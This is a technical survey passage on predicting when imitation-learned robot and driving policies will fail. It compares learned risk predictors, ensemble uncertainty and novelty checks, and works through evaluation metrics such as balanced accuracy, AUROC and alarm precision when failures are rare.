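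A network trained on supervisors' takeovers can mark a familiar state as dangerous. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. Every demonstration passes through this state, so the ensemble's uncertainty is low there even though small errors are dangerous. If supervisors often take over at this point, the network will predict high risk even if the ensemble's members agree.

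In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool compared a learned predictor with an uncertainty score on recorded drives in Switzerland. One network predicted the driver's steering angle and speed, and a second learned to predict whether the first would deviate from the driver by more than a set amount within the next two seconds. The researchers assigned the scenes with the highest predicted risk to the human driver. This removed more failures than assigning the same share of driving by the first network's uncertainty, measured with dropout.

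The comparison favors the learned predictor because it was trained on the same kind of failure that the test counted. Those failures were disagreements with the human driver rather than dangerous situations. Many occurred at intersections, where the driving network had no information about which way the driver intended to turn. A learned predictor's usefulness is therefore limited by its labels. Hecker and colleagues also trained the predictor and the driving network on separate data, because the driving network makes unrealistically few errors on its own training examples. Any predictor of a policy's failures needs the same precaution.

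### Predicting disengagements from planned actions

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive on sidewalks by learning from disengagements. A person followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it had hit, or was about to hit, an obstacle, and likewise when it entered or was about to enter the street or a driveway. The person had only these reasons to step in, so the logged takeovers reflect few of the mixed motives found in road tests.

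The network takes one image from the front camera and a planned sequence of steering commands. It processes the image and then steps through the commands, predicting for each one the probability that the robot will be disengaged at that point. The labels are the robot's recorded state, engaged or disengaged, at every half meter.

The data covered 17.4 kilometers and contained 1,926 disengagements among 34,800 data points. Kahn and colleagues made two changes to the usual training procedure:

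- Half of the sequences in every training batch end in a disengagement, so that the network sees enough of them.
- When a recording reaches a disengagement before the planned sequence is over, the program fills the remaining steps with random commands and labels them all "disengaged". This assumes that no later command would have rescued the robot.

Balancing the batches inflates the predicted probabilities. Suppose 5 percent of sequences in use end in a disengagement, but half of the training sequences do. The odds the network learns are then 19 times too high. It assigns 50 percent to a plan with a true risk of 5 percent, and 16 percent to a plan with a true risk of 1 percent. It still ranks the plans correctly, but a gate's threshold has to come from separate runs in which disengagements are as rare as they are in use.

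LaND uses the predictions to steer. At each step the planner samples 8,192 command sequences and searches for one that minimizes

Σₕ ( d̂ₜ₊ₕ + α · ‖aₜ₊ₕ − g‖² )

where d̂ is the predicted probability of disengagement, a the steering command and g the desired heading. The weight α determines how strongly the robot prefers that heading. It was zero in the experiments because the routes had no junctions. The robot carries out the first command and plans again.

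On 2.3 kilometers of new sidewalk, LaND drove an average of 87.5 meters between disengagements, compared with 13.4 meters for behavior cloning trained on the same data. On another 1.3 kilometers, further training on the robot's own runs raised the average from 101 to 218 meters. This further training and its evaluation used the same stretch of sidewalk, so some of the gain may not carry over to other places.

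A gate could run the same network on the commands that an imitation-learned policy plans to execute. If the policy's plan is risky but another plan is safe, the robot could switch plans. If every plan is risky, it needs a person to take over. Ensemble uncertainty can't be used to distinguish these two situations. Kahn and colleagues did not build such a gate, and a person had to watch their robot throughout.

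### Learning the chance of reaching the goal

ThriftyDAgger learns risk from task outcomes instead of takeovers. It requires a test that a program can apply to decide whether the robot has reached the goal, such as whether the ring is on the cylinder. For an action a in state s, it defines

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ · 1_G(sₜ₊ₖ) ]

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a)

The indicator 1_G equals 1 when a state is in the set of goal states G, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all future steps k, and E averages over what may happen if the policy keeps control. Since a run ends at the goal, Q is the probability of reaching it, reduced slightly for each step it takes. Q̂ is a network's estimate of Q. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, so a policy with a 60 percent chance of reaching the goal in 100 steps has a Q of 0.594 and a risk of 0.406.

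The network learns Q from a target of 1 in goal states. In any other state, the target is γ times the network's own estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there. High values therefore spread backward from the goal to the states that lead to it. If the ring is wedged against the cylinder and stays there, the state's value must equal γ times itself. This is only possible if the value is zero, so the risk is 1.

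The training data includes the supervisor's actions and the robot's own runs. In the ring task, the policy completed ten extra test runs after every 2,000 steps to supply outcomes. Every training batch contained 10 percent goal states, which would otherwise be rare. The risk estimate can be fairly rough, because it only has to separate risky states from the rest, not choose the best action.

A network trained on outcomes avoids copying the supervisor's habits, but the policy has to fail sometimes for the network to learn to recognize failure. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) object in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* that this may be unacceptable where failures are dangerous.

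They also found that Q tends to rise as a task progresses, which makes a fixed threshold unsuitable. Suppose a policy completes 60 percent of its runs. At the start, the risk is about 0.4 even when nothing is wrong. Near the end, the risk with a crooked ring might be only 0.3, because most crooked rings still slide into place. A threshold of 0.35 would trigger an interruption at the start of every run but not for the crooked ring. Varying the threshold over the course of the task would reduce this problem.

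### Treating the moments before a takeover as failures

Liu and colleagues wanted a monitor that could learn about failure without causing any. They label the states just before each takeover as failures, on the grounds that the supervisor steps in when the robot is doing something wrong. The monitor has four parts, which together look a short way into the future:

1. An encoder turns camera images and the robot's joint readings into a short list of numbers, the latent state.
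2. The policy proposes an action for that latent state.
3. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state. It includes a random element, so repeated predictions differ.
4. A classifier reads the recent states and actions and estimates the probability of failure.

The program alternates between the policy and the dynamics model to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It flags the current state if the average failure probability over these futures exceeds 0.6. It raises an alarm only when 5 of the last 10 states have a flag, so that a single odd prediction doesn't interrupt the robot. The alarm calls a person to watch and decide whether to take over.

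The classifier has three classes: failure, normal operation and human control. Human control is a separate class because a supervisor correcting a bad grasp passes through states that look much like the bad grasp itself. With only two classes, these states would have to be labeled normal, which would blur the boundary between normal operation and failure. Liu and colleagues report that the third class made the classifier more accurate.

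The researchers tested the system over three rounds of deployment and retraining, on two simulated tasks and two real ones. They kept the number of interventions similar for both methods. In the table, success means the robot and its human helper completed the task together. Overlap is the number of time steps that both the method and a human observer marked as failing, divided by the number that either marked.

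| Task | Success, Liu and colleagues (rounds 2, 3) | Success, ThriftyDAgger (rounds 1, 2, 3) | Overlap, Liu and colleagues | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5%, 100% | 86.6%, 90.0%, 88.1% | 0.279 | 0.153 |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2%, 98.7% | 79.5%, 75.6%, 77.5% | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5%, 92.5% | 23.1%, 50.9%, 57.5% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
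| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0%, 82.9% | 44.0%, 62.0%, 70.0% | 0.255 | 0.197 |

The monitor has no result for round 1 because a person watched that entire round to produce the first takeover labels. This gave it closely supervised data that ThriftyDAgger did not get, so the monitor's higher success rates are not due to better alarms alone.

The overlap scores are low even for the better method. If the observer and the monitor each marked 100 steps of nut assembly, they would agree on only 44 of them at an overlap of 0.279 and 27 at 0.153. The measure also favors a monitor trained on human takeovers, since it measures agreement with a person's judgment, not whether the robot would have failed. Each task had only one human subject, so the results don't show whether a monitor trained on one person's takeovers would match another's judgment. A later version for many tasks, *Multi-Task Interactive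 Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), involved five operators. Both systems are for slow manipulation, where a person can easily correct a mistake.

PATO, another method in the comparison, is a more direct test of uncertainty because it has no learned estimate of risk. It combines an ensemble's disagreement with uncertainty about the predicted future. Its overlap with the human labels was between 0.078 and 0.120. Liu and colleagues attribute many of the ensembles' false alarms to moments such as closing or opening the gripper, when demonstrations differ in timing and the ensemble members disagree for harmless reasons.

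### Comparing the robot's action with the supervisor's

Cai and colleagues call their method the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM). It trains a network to produce a high value when a supervisor would probably intervene. The inputs are the current observation and the action that the policy proposes. The labels come from states in which the supervisor has acted:

- The supervisor's own action gets the label −1.
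- The policy's action in the same state gets +1 if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a set amount, and no label otherwise.

A second term in the training objective makes the value of each state depend on the values of the states that follow it. The network can then predict a mistake several steps ahead, including in states where the supervisor has never acted. Removing this term lowered the trained policy's success rate from 82 to 57 percent.

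AIM can catch errors that the ensemble makes with confidence. If all the members agree on steering straight ahead where the supervisor turned, doubt is zero, but AIM still labels the action +1. AIM also updates its labels after the policy is retrained. It compares the new policy's actions with the stored human ones and removes the +1 from states the policy has mastered, without any new work by the supervisor.

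Cai and colleagues expect requests for help to decline for this reason. But AIM, like ThriftyDAgger, keeps updating its threshold so that a fixed share of logged states, here 5 percent, lies above it. Requests therefore become rarer only if the robot now encounters states with lower values than those in the log.

In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert help, AIM's policy succeeded in 82 percent of test runs, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger's and 60 percent for EnsembleDAgger's. In a grid world where the robot has to find its way through four rooms, AIM reached 63 percent, ThriftyDAgger 42 percent and EnsembleDAgger 38 percent.

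However, the "human" in these experiments was a trained neural network. During the opening runs, it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, the same rule AIM uses to create its labels. The tests therefore show that AIM can learn this rule, but not that people follow it. The *Q-OIL* experiments with real supervisors suggest that people often don't, because the quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. A robot that has stalled while making reasonable movements might never trigger AIM.

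### How detailed the labels must be

A builder can label every step of a run or only its outcome. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) compared the two kinds of label using π₀-FAST, a vision-language-action policy that produces movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text. For each token they computed four measures of uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. They trained a small network to predict from the sequence of these measures whether the robot needed help.

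Under strong supervision, an expert marked each step as needing help if the robot's action did not contribute to the task. Under weak supervision, the only label was whether the run had succeeded. This training method assumed that a failed run contained at least one step that should have triggered an alarm, and the network had to learn to identify it. The third method was a conformal threshold on entropy, set to miss at most 20 percent of the steps that needed help.

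The table compares their predictions with the expert's step-by-step labels on four real tasks. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. The last column shows results after the researchers moved the objects or added new ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supervision | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
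| Weak supervision | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Conformal threshold | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The conformal threshold stayed within its guaranteed miss rate in the original scenes, missing 18 percent of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of its alarms were false. In the changed scenes it missed 25 percent. Its F1 there was slightly higher than that of strong supervision, but it still performed poorly, with an accuracy of 0.50.

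Weak supervision did much better at predicting only whether a run would fail. In the original scenes, its accuracy for whole runs was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for strong supervision. But it raised alarms later. In a separate analysis, its first alarm in a failed run came at step 7.9 on average, compared with 5.6 for strong supervision. It raised fewer alarms in successful runs, with 0.12 per run compared with 0.71.

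A takeover gives more information than a run's outcome because it records when a person intervened, and nobody has to label every step. But it marks only one point in the run, often a late one, so having a reviewer label when the trouble began would bring the log closer to strong supervision. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are subjective, since experts can disagree about what counts as progress.

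Their results also show that learned risk prediction and uncertainty estimates can be combined. The network's only inputs were uncertainty measures, and it used their pattern across a whole series of tokens, whereas the conformal method used one summary number. Someone with a complete HG-DAgger log could try the same with the ensemble by training a small network on the last few seconds of the ensemble's uncertainty and on each member's proposed action.

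### What a learned predictor costs

A network is harder to fit than a threshold because it has thousands of adjustable weights or more instead of one number, and the examples that matter most are rare. In the earlier invented log, 80 takeovers occurred in 10,000 steps, so a network that never predicts a takeover is right on 99.2 percent of steps. Labeling the ten steps before each of the 20 dangerous takeovers as positive gives 200 positive examples, but they come from only 20 situations. For a fair test, all the steps from a run must go into the same set, either training or test.

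The shortage is a bigger problem when success and failure differ only in small visual details. *UniIntervene* (2026) compares its method with a failure predictor that uses images from two cameras. The predictor's F1 was 0.33 for inserting a memory module into a computer and 0.25 for folding a towel, and it was unreliable when failures were hard to see. For example, a module that is a millimeter out of place looks almost the same as one that fits.

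A learned predictor also picks up more of the supervisor's biases than a threshold does. If a nervous supervisor takes over at every sharp bend, a threshold on doubt shifts somewhat, but a predictor learns to rate sharp bends as dangerous. If the supervisor takes over late, the predictor learns to recognize the last moment before a crash instead of the first sign of trouble.

One way to reduce this bias is to train on whether the takeover helped. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* used 134 simulated exploration runs to train a robot to estimate how much progress it would make alone and after an intervention. The robot learned to ask for help mainly when it expected to make little progress alone and expected an intervention to be useful. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in ten-minute sessions. The learned rule produced an average of 10.7 alerts, compared with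 17.0 for fixed limits on movement and explored area. Of the learned rule's alerts, 63 percent led to a useful intervention, compared with 47 percent for the fixed limits. This approach works for exploration because the robot can measure its progress within seconds, but no similar gain appears in the log when a takeover prevents a crash.

A further bias can build up once the predictor's alarms determine when a person watches. In the procedure of Liu and colleagues, people monitor the robot only after an alarm, and the system then retrains on everything it has recorded. If the predictor misses a danger, nobody takes over, and those steps enter the next training set without a failure label. Retraining on them may make the predictor more confident in its mistake. A builder can counter this by having a person watch a random sample of complete runs in every round.

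A predictor trained on the old policy's failures may not fit the new policy, so it may need retraining after each update. In simulation, *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) collected 50 new runs after every update to retrain two learned failure detectors. It left both out of the real-robot tests because the 20 runs available there gave very unstable thresholds.

Their own gate avoids retraining by using a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete. It raises an alarm when this estimate drops suddenly or stalls. On four simulated tasks, its best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, higher than ThriftyDAgger and the other methods they tested. But the gate reacts only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when a robot arm drops a block but not when a car is about to crash.

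### Why designs add a novelty check

The most serious weakness of a learned predictor is that it produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. The policy needed a gate because it has the same weakness. LaND's network learned about obstacles, streets and driveways. If the robot came to an open trench, the network might well predict a low risk because the trench resembles clear pavement more than anything that led to a disengagement.

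ThriftyDAgger relies on its risk estimate only in familiar states, where the ensemble's variance is low and the risk network has the data to make a reasonable estimate. In a novel state, high variance alone triggers a request for help, even if the estimated risk is misleadingly low.

Liu and colleagues apply the same principle without an ensemble. Before running the classifier, their program measures how far the imagined futures are from the nearest states in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is too large, the program treats the situation as novel and signals for help. In both simulated tasks, the combined system succeeded more often than either check alone. The novelty check detected broadly unfamiliar situations, and the classifier detected small errors at critical points, such as a slight misalignment.

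ThriftyDAgger's ring task allows a rough comparison of doubt, measured by the novelty check, and learned risk, measured by the risk check. Hoque and colleagues trained one policy with only the novelty check and another with only the risk check. Each succeeded in 49 of 100 runs on its own. With a person available to help, the novelty-check policy succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, the risk-check policy in 12, and a version with both checks in all 20. The risk check triggered 12 requests for help and the novelty check 30, so the risk check's lower success rate may partly reflect a stricter threshold, but the result gives no reason to replace doubt with learned risk.

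When the checks are combined, the gate misses a failure only if both scores miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops the robot. The builder therefore has to split the permitted false-alarm rate between the checks, as with ThriftyDAgger's request budget. If each check is allowed 5 percent instead of 10, conformal calibration needs at least 19 successful runs instead of 9.

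## Testing whether the score predicts failure

A builder can't tell from a log of takeovers whether high ensemble uncertainty predicts failure, because after a takeover no one can see whether the policy would have failed on its own. To test this, the builder has to let the policy run without help, record the uncertainty throughout, and compare the runs that fail with the runs that succeed.

### How to run the test

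The builder first freezes the policy and the threshold, then collects new runs that played no part in training or calibration. Nobody steps in during these runs, so failures must do little harm. The runs therefore usually use a simulator, a real car among simulated obstacles, or a robot arm that can at worst drop a bowl. The builder judges whether each run succeeded by a rule that does not use the uncertainty score.

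The result needs two separate numbers. The detection rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm, and the true-negative rate is the share of successful runs without one. (Subtracting them from 1 gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.) Ordinary accuracy is misleading when failures are rare, because a gate that never closes is then right almost every time. Balanced accuracy gives failed and successful runs equal weight instead:

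balanced accuracy = (detection rate + true-negative rate) / 2

A gate that never closes scores 0.5, and so does one that is always closed.

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. In the invented log used earlier to compare thresholds, a threshold of 1.0 flags 15 of the 20 dangerous takeovers and correctly leaves 16 of the 20 successful runs unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The more cautious threshold of 0.6 gives 0.68, and 1.42 gives 0.75. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether missed dangers or false alarms are more common, so a builder should always look at both rates.

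The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The invented log has 400 possible pairs of a dangerous takeover and a successful run. Doubt is higher at the takeover in 339 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. It drops to 0.72 with only the last five takeovers, because the early ones, which come from barely trained networks, inflate the higher figure.

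The number of failures in a test limits how precisely it can estimate an alarm's miss rate. If the alarm catches all ten failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Adding hundreds of successful runs would not narrow that range.

An alarm is useful only if it leaves the fallback enough time to act, but many tests count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection. When failed runs continue until a time limit, even a timer can appear to predict failure. If the timer sounds once a run has lasted longer than 90 percent of successful runs, it catches every failure that reaches the limit and interrupts 10 percent of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, although its warnings come far too late. Long runs also give a score unrelated to failure more chances to cross a threshold. If the score has a 1 percent chance of crossing it at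 each decision, a successful run of 10 decisions sets off an alarm about 10 percent of the time, and a failed run of 21 decisions about 19 percent of the time.

A test should report how long before the failure each alarm came, and compare the score with simple baselines such as a timer, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the number of demonstrations of the task. If a baseline predicts failure as well as the score does, there is little reason to train an ensemble.

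### The evidence from HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues tested two different things: whether HG-DAgger trains a better driver, and whether doubt shows where that driver is likely to fail.

For the first question, they compared three policies on the test vehicle, using the same five random arrangements of simulated parked cars. The last column shows how far each policy's distribution of steering angles was from the human driver's, so lower values mean more similar steering.

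| Training method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The published rates imply that the behavior cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometer. Even with no collisions in a kilometer, the true rate could be as high as three per kilometer, so the difference between zero collisions and one means little. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for firm conclusions. In simulation, where they tested every policy on the same eight arrangements, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control.

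The doubt score was tested in simulation, where the finished policy drove from random starting states inside and outside the estimated permitted set.

| Starting state | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside the permitted set | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent when the car started outside the set as when it started inside, and road departures were 20 times as frequent. Kelly and colleagues drew both groups of starting states from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds, so that the outside group would not consist of hopeless situations. The car always started at 4 to 5 meters per second, pointing no more than 15 degrees off the direction of the road.

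The range of starting positions weakens the comparison, however. As printed, it is 12 meters wide, but the two lanes together are only 6 meters wide, so half of the range lies off the road. Doubt is probably high there, so those starts would mostly fall in the outside group, and part of the difference would come from cars that had already left the road. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs. The collision and departure rates for the inside group are identical, which would happen if the policy had one of each in about 1,650 meters.

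Kelly and colleagues used the policy trained on the vehicle when they compared doubt with free space over 40 obstacle layouts and found that the learned threshold was close to the best possible. They calculated doubt at points along arcs that the car could drive and filled in the values between them. They counted everything off the road or inside a parked car as occupied.

The close match supports HG-DAgger's way of setting the threshold more than it supports doubt as a score. The policy's inputs already include the distances to the lane edges and to the nearest car in each lane. A few handwritten limits on those distances might produce an equally good map, but the paper doesn't compare doubt with such a rule. The paper acknowledges that free space only approximates safe space. For example, a car moving at 5 meters per second one meter behind a parked car is in free space but about to crash.

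Both tests measure uncertainty at fixed places. Neither raises an alarm while the policy is driving, so they don't show how often alarms would interrupt a successful run or how long before a crash they would come. No other controller took over when uncertainty was high. The obstacles were always simulated, even on the real vehicle, where the team had to halt testing whenever a pedestrian or another vehicle entered the area.

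### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested alarms during driving. Their networks steered a simulated car from camera images and had learned by behavior cloning from more than 32,000 images, all recorded in sunny weather. The networks output only a steering angle, so an ensemble's uncertainty was the variance of that angle. HG-DAgger's formula gives the same score for a single output, so the study tests that score with images as input instead of a few measured distances.

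The test recordings contained 265 occasions on which the car left the track, in three kinds of conditions:

- Extreme weather and lighting, such as snow at night, which the networks had never seen.
- Milder rain, fog and snow.
- Sunny weather, but with a deliberately faulty driving network.

Grewal and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to the uncertainty in normal sunny driving and, for the ensembles, set the threshold so that only 0.1 percent of normal time windows should exceed it. They then checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. Earlier research with the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough to prevent a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour. The car travels about 40 meters in that time.

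The table gives averages over the three warning times. In each cell, the first number is the share of failures with an alarm, and the second is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 92%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100%, 42% | 92%, 96% | 95%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 91% | 93%, 98% |
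| Dropout, 32 samples | 96%, 22% | 83%, 26% | 95%, 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95%, 72% | 84%, 44% | 57%, 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94%, 19% | 75%, 12% | 95%, 43% |

SelfOracle uses a separate network that reconstructs each camera image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. It works well in snow but misses many failures of a faulty network on a sunny road, where most images look normal. ThirdEye uses maps showing which parts of the image most influence the steering.

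Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles detected most failures with no false alarms, even with few members. For small ensembles, the table supports this only when the driving network was faulty. In extreme weather, more than half of the alarms from the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks were false, and only the ensemble of 50 had no false alarms. Detection also declined as the required warning time grew. With ten networks, it was 100 percent at one second, 98 percent at two and 88 percent at three. In milder weather, it was 79 percent at three seconds.

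Several features of the test make the results look better than they would be for a working gate. The researchers tried five threshold levels and reported each method at its best one, chosen using the same failures that the test counted. A builder has to choose the threshold before seeing those failures. The paper is also inconsistent about where false alarms were measured. According to the method description, they come from normal sunny laps, but according to the discussion of the results, precision refers to the unusual conditions. If they come from the sunny laps, the test doesn't measure false alarms when the car is driving well in bad weather, a case that matters greatly in practice.

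The ensembles also did not drive the car in the test. The researchers trained them later and ran them on images recorded in earlier studies. The good results for faulty networks therefore show that an ensemble of sound networks becomes uncertain as a separate, faulty network steers the car off course. In HG-DAgger the ensemble itself drives, and a fault in the training data would affect all of its members.

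### Velocity-field disagreement and its rivals

Römer and colleagues' 2026 tests of velocity-field disagreement come closer to what a gate has to do, because the same policy acts and supplies the score, and the runs include both successes and failures under the same conditions. The tests use the three settings described with the conformal thresholds: 200 runs of simulated block pushing for each of ten trained ensembles, 1,800 runs of household tasks, and 152 runs on a real arm.

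They compared the score with four others on the same runs, setting thresholds the same way. Two of the four measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One estimates the observation's likelihood under a model of the training data. The other trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations, so a large copying error suggests that an observation is unfamiliar. The remaining two use a single policy's actions. Action entropy measures how widely the actions spread when the program samples many chunks at once, and plan consistency measures how much the policy's plans change from one decision to the next. The table shows averages over the three settings.

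| Score | Detection rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 63% | 81% | 72% |
| Likelihood of the observation | 69% | 58% | 64% |
| Copying error | 71% | 54% | 62% |
| Action entropy | 40% | 82% | 61% |
| Plan consistency | 27% | 85% | 56% |

The headline results are a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, 8 points above the best alternative, and a true-negative rate of 81 percent. They imply the detection rate, because balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

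detection rate = 2 × 72% − 81% = 63%

More than a third of the failures produced no alarm. The scores based on unfamiliar observations caught more failures, but they also interrupted more than 40 percent of successful runs. Velocity-field disagreement ranks first because it is less likely to interrupt the robot when a scene is new but the policy can handle it.

The lead nearly disappears when earlier warnings count for more. Römer and colleagues also report a measure that discounts each detection by how late it came, as a fraction of the length of the task's longest run. On this measure, velocity-field disagreement averages 0.60 and the likelihood of the observation 0.59. On the real arm, the first alarm in a detected failure came, on average, after about half the length of the longest run. The measure does not show whether the alarm came before or after the robot's mistake, so a run still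 counts as detected if the arm drops a bowl and the alarm sounds ten seconds later.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks on the real arm. The score detected 86 percent of failures when the robot placed a bowl on a plate, 64 percent when it stacked bowls, and 30 percent when it put a toy brick in a drawer and closed it. In the drawer task, the likelihood of the observation was the better score, with a balanced accuracy of 71 percent against 60 percent.

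Combining scores could reduce the false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only when both the copying error and action entropy stay high over a short period. They reason that policies can often cope with a new scene, and that uncertain actions can occur briefly even in successful runs, but that the two together usually indicate failure. ThriftyDAgger needs only one of its two signals. At given thresholds, requiring both signals cannot raise the false-alarm rate, but it misses every failure that raises just one of them. The 2026 comparison tested the two signals separately, so it doesn't show how the combination would have ranked.

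### What an alarm means when failures are rare

In tests by Römer and colleagues, the policy failed in 80 percent of block-pushing runs, 51 percent of household runs and 44 percent of runs on the real arm. A robot in regular use should fail much less often, so a larger share of its alarms would be false even if the rates of false alarms and missed failures stayed the same.

Suppose 5 percent of runs fail. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and 950 succeed. With a detection rate of 63 percent, about 32 of the failures set off an alarm. With a true-negative rate of 81 percent, about 180 of the successful runs do too. Only 32 of the 212 alarms, or 15 percent, are correct. In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

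share of alarms that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 77% |

The result varies little across the three settings. At a failure rate of 5 percent, 15 percent of alarms would be correct with the error rates from block pushing, 12 percent with those from the household tasks, and 20 percent with those from the real arm.

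An alarm is still informative, since the chance of failure is 15 percent after an alarm and 2.3 percent without one, compared with 5 percent overall. Whether this is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. Slowing down for a few seconds is reasonable when the chance of failure is 15 percent, but a person called to inspect the robot will find nothing wrong about six times out of seven.

For half of the alarms to be correct at this failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 19 percent to 3.3 percent while the detection rate stayed the same. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rates are possible, at least in a narrow setting. Its model learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after a given series of commands, and it raises an alarm when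 the real image departs from this. The model does not measure the policy's uncertainty, which Huang, Cai and colleagues argue is only an indirect sign of failure. For example, the cables that move surgical instruments can make the actual motion differ from the commanded one, even if the policy is certain about the command.

With the camera on the robot's wrist, their main model detected 95.6 percent of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. If 5 percent of the robot's runs failed, about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. Over four training runs, the detection rate averaged 93.4 percent and the false-alarm rate 4.7 percent, so only about half of the alarms would be correct. A difference of two points in the false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal.

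These figures aren't directly comparable with those for velocity-field disagreement. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by opening the gripper or freezing the camera image, and such abrupt faults may be easier to detect than a policy's own gradual errors. The alarm also came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. A monitor that compares what happened with what should have happened can't warn of a failure before it begins, but an uncertainty score might.

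### Counting demonstrations works as well

Römer and colleagues also tested whether disagreement at the start of a task predicts how often the policy will complete it. For SmolVLA, the rank correlation between a task's average disagreement and its failure rate was 0.71, where 1 means that both measures rank the tasks in the same order. It was 0.53 and 0.44 for two larger policies. Keller and colleagues repeated this test with SmolVLA in October 2026 and added a baseline that uses only the number of demonstrations of each task in the policy's training data, not the robot's observations. It treats tasks with fewer demonstrations as more uncertain.

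They scored the same policies before and after ten rounds of adding randomly chosen demonstrations. The table shows averages over these two stages and three training runs. The heads are the scores that Keller and colleagues compute from a single policy's embeddings.

| Score | Rank correlation with failure rate, across tasks | Benefit of handing over uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 |
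| Vision-language head | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Action head | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a test of referral. A second policy, trained on demonstrations of all the tasks, stood in for a human supervisor. It succeeded in about 80 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent at first and about 50 percent later for the policy under test. For each score, the researchers handed over the most uncertain starting situations to the stronger policy and measured how much the combined success rate improved. A value of 0 means the improvement was no better than from handing over situations at random, and 1 means it was as good as from choosing them with hindsight.

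The count did at least as well as every uncertainty score on both measures. The reason is clearest before the new demonstrations, when the policy had been trained on demonstrations of three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of runs on those three and almost always failed on the other seven. Any score that separates the two groups of tasks will correlate strongly with failure, even if it contains no other information.

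A high correlation across tasks is therefore weak evidence that a score can pick out the runs that will fail. Uncertainty scores may still be useful, because counting a task's demonstrations requires knowing which task the robot is doing, and the count doesn't change when the scene is new or a camera breaks.

To test that directly, Keller and colleagues compared starting situations within the same task. After the ten rounds, velocity-field disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.55, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.60. If one run of a task failed and another succeeded, disagreement at the start was higher for the failed run 55 percent of the time. The action head did somewhat better, at 0.61. In the referral test, when the comparison stayed within tasks, velocity-field disagreement achieved 7 percent of the possible benefit and the action head achieved 11 percent.

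Part of the problem is chance, which no score computed before the robot moves can predict. The researchers ran the policy three times from each starting situation, and 44 percent of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs with the same start. Another 27 to 37 percent came from differences between tasks, leaving only 20 to 25 percent for lasting differences between starting situations within a task.

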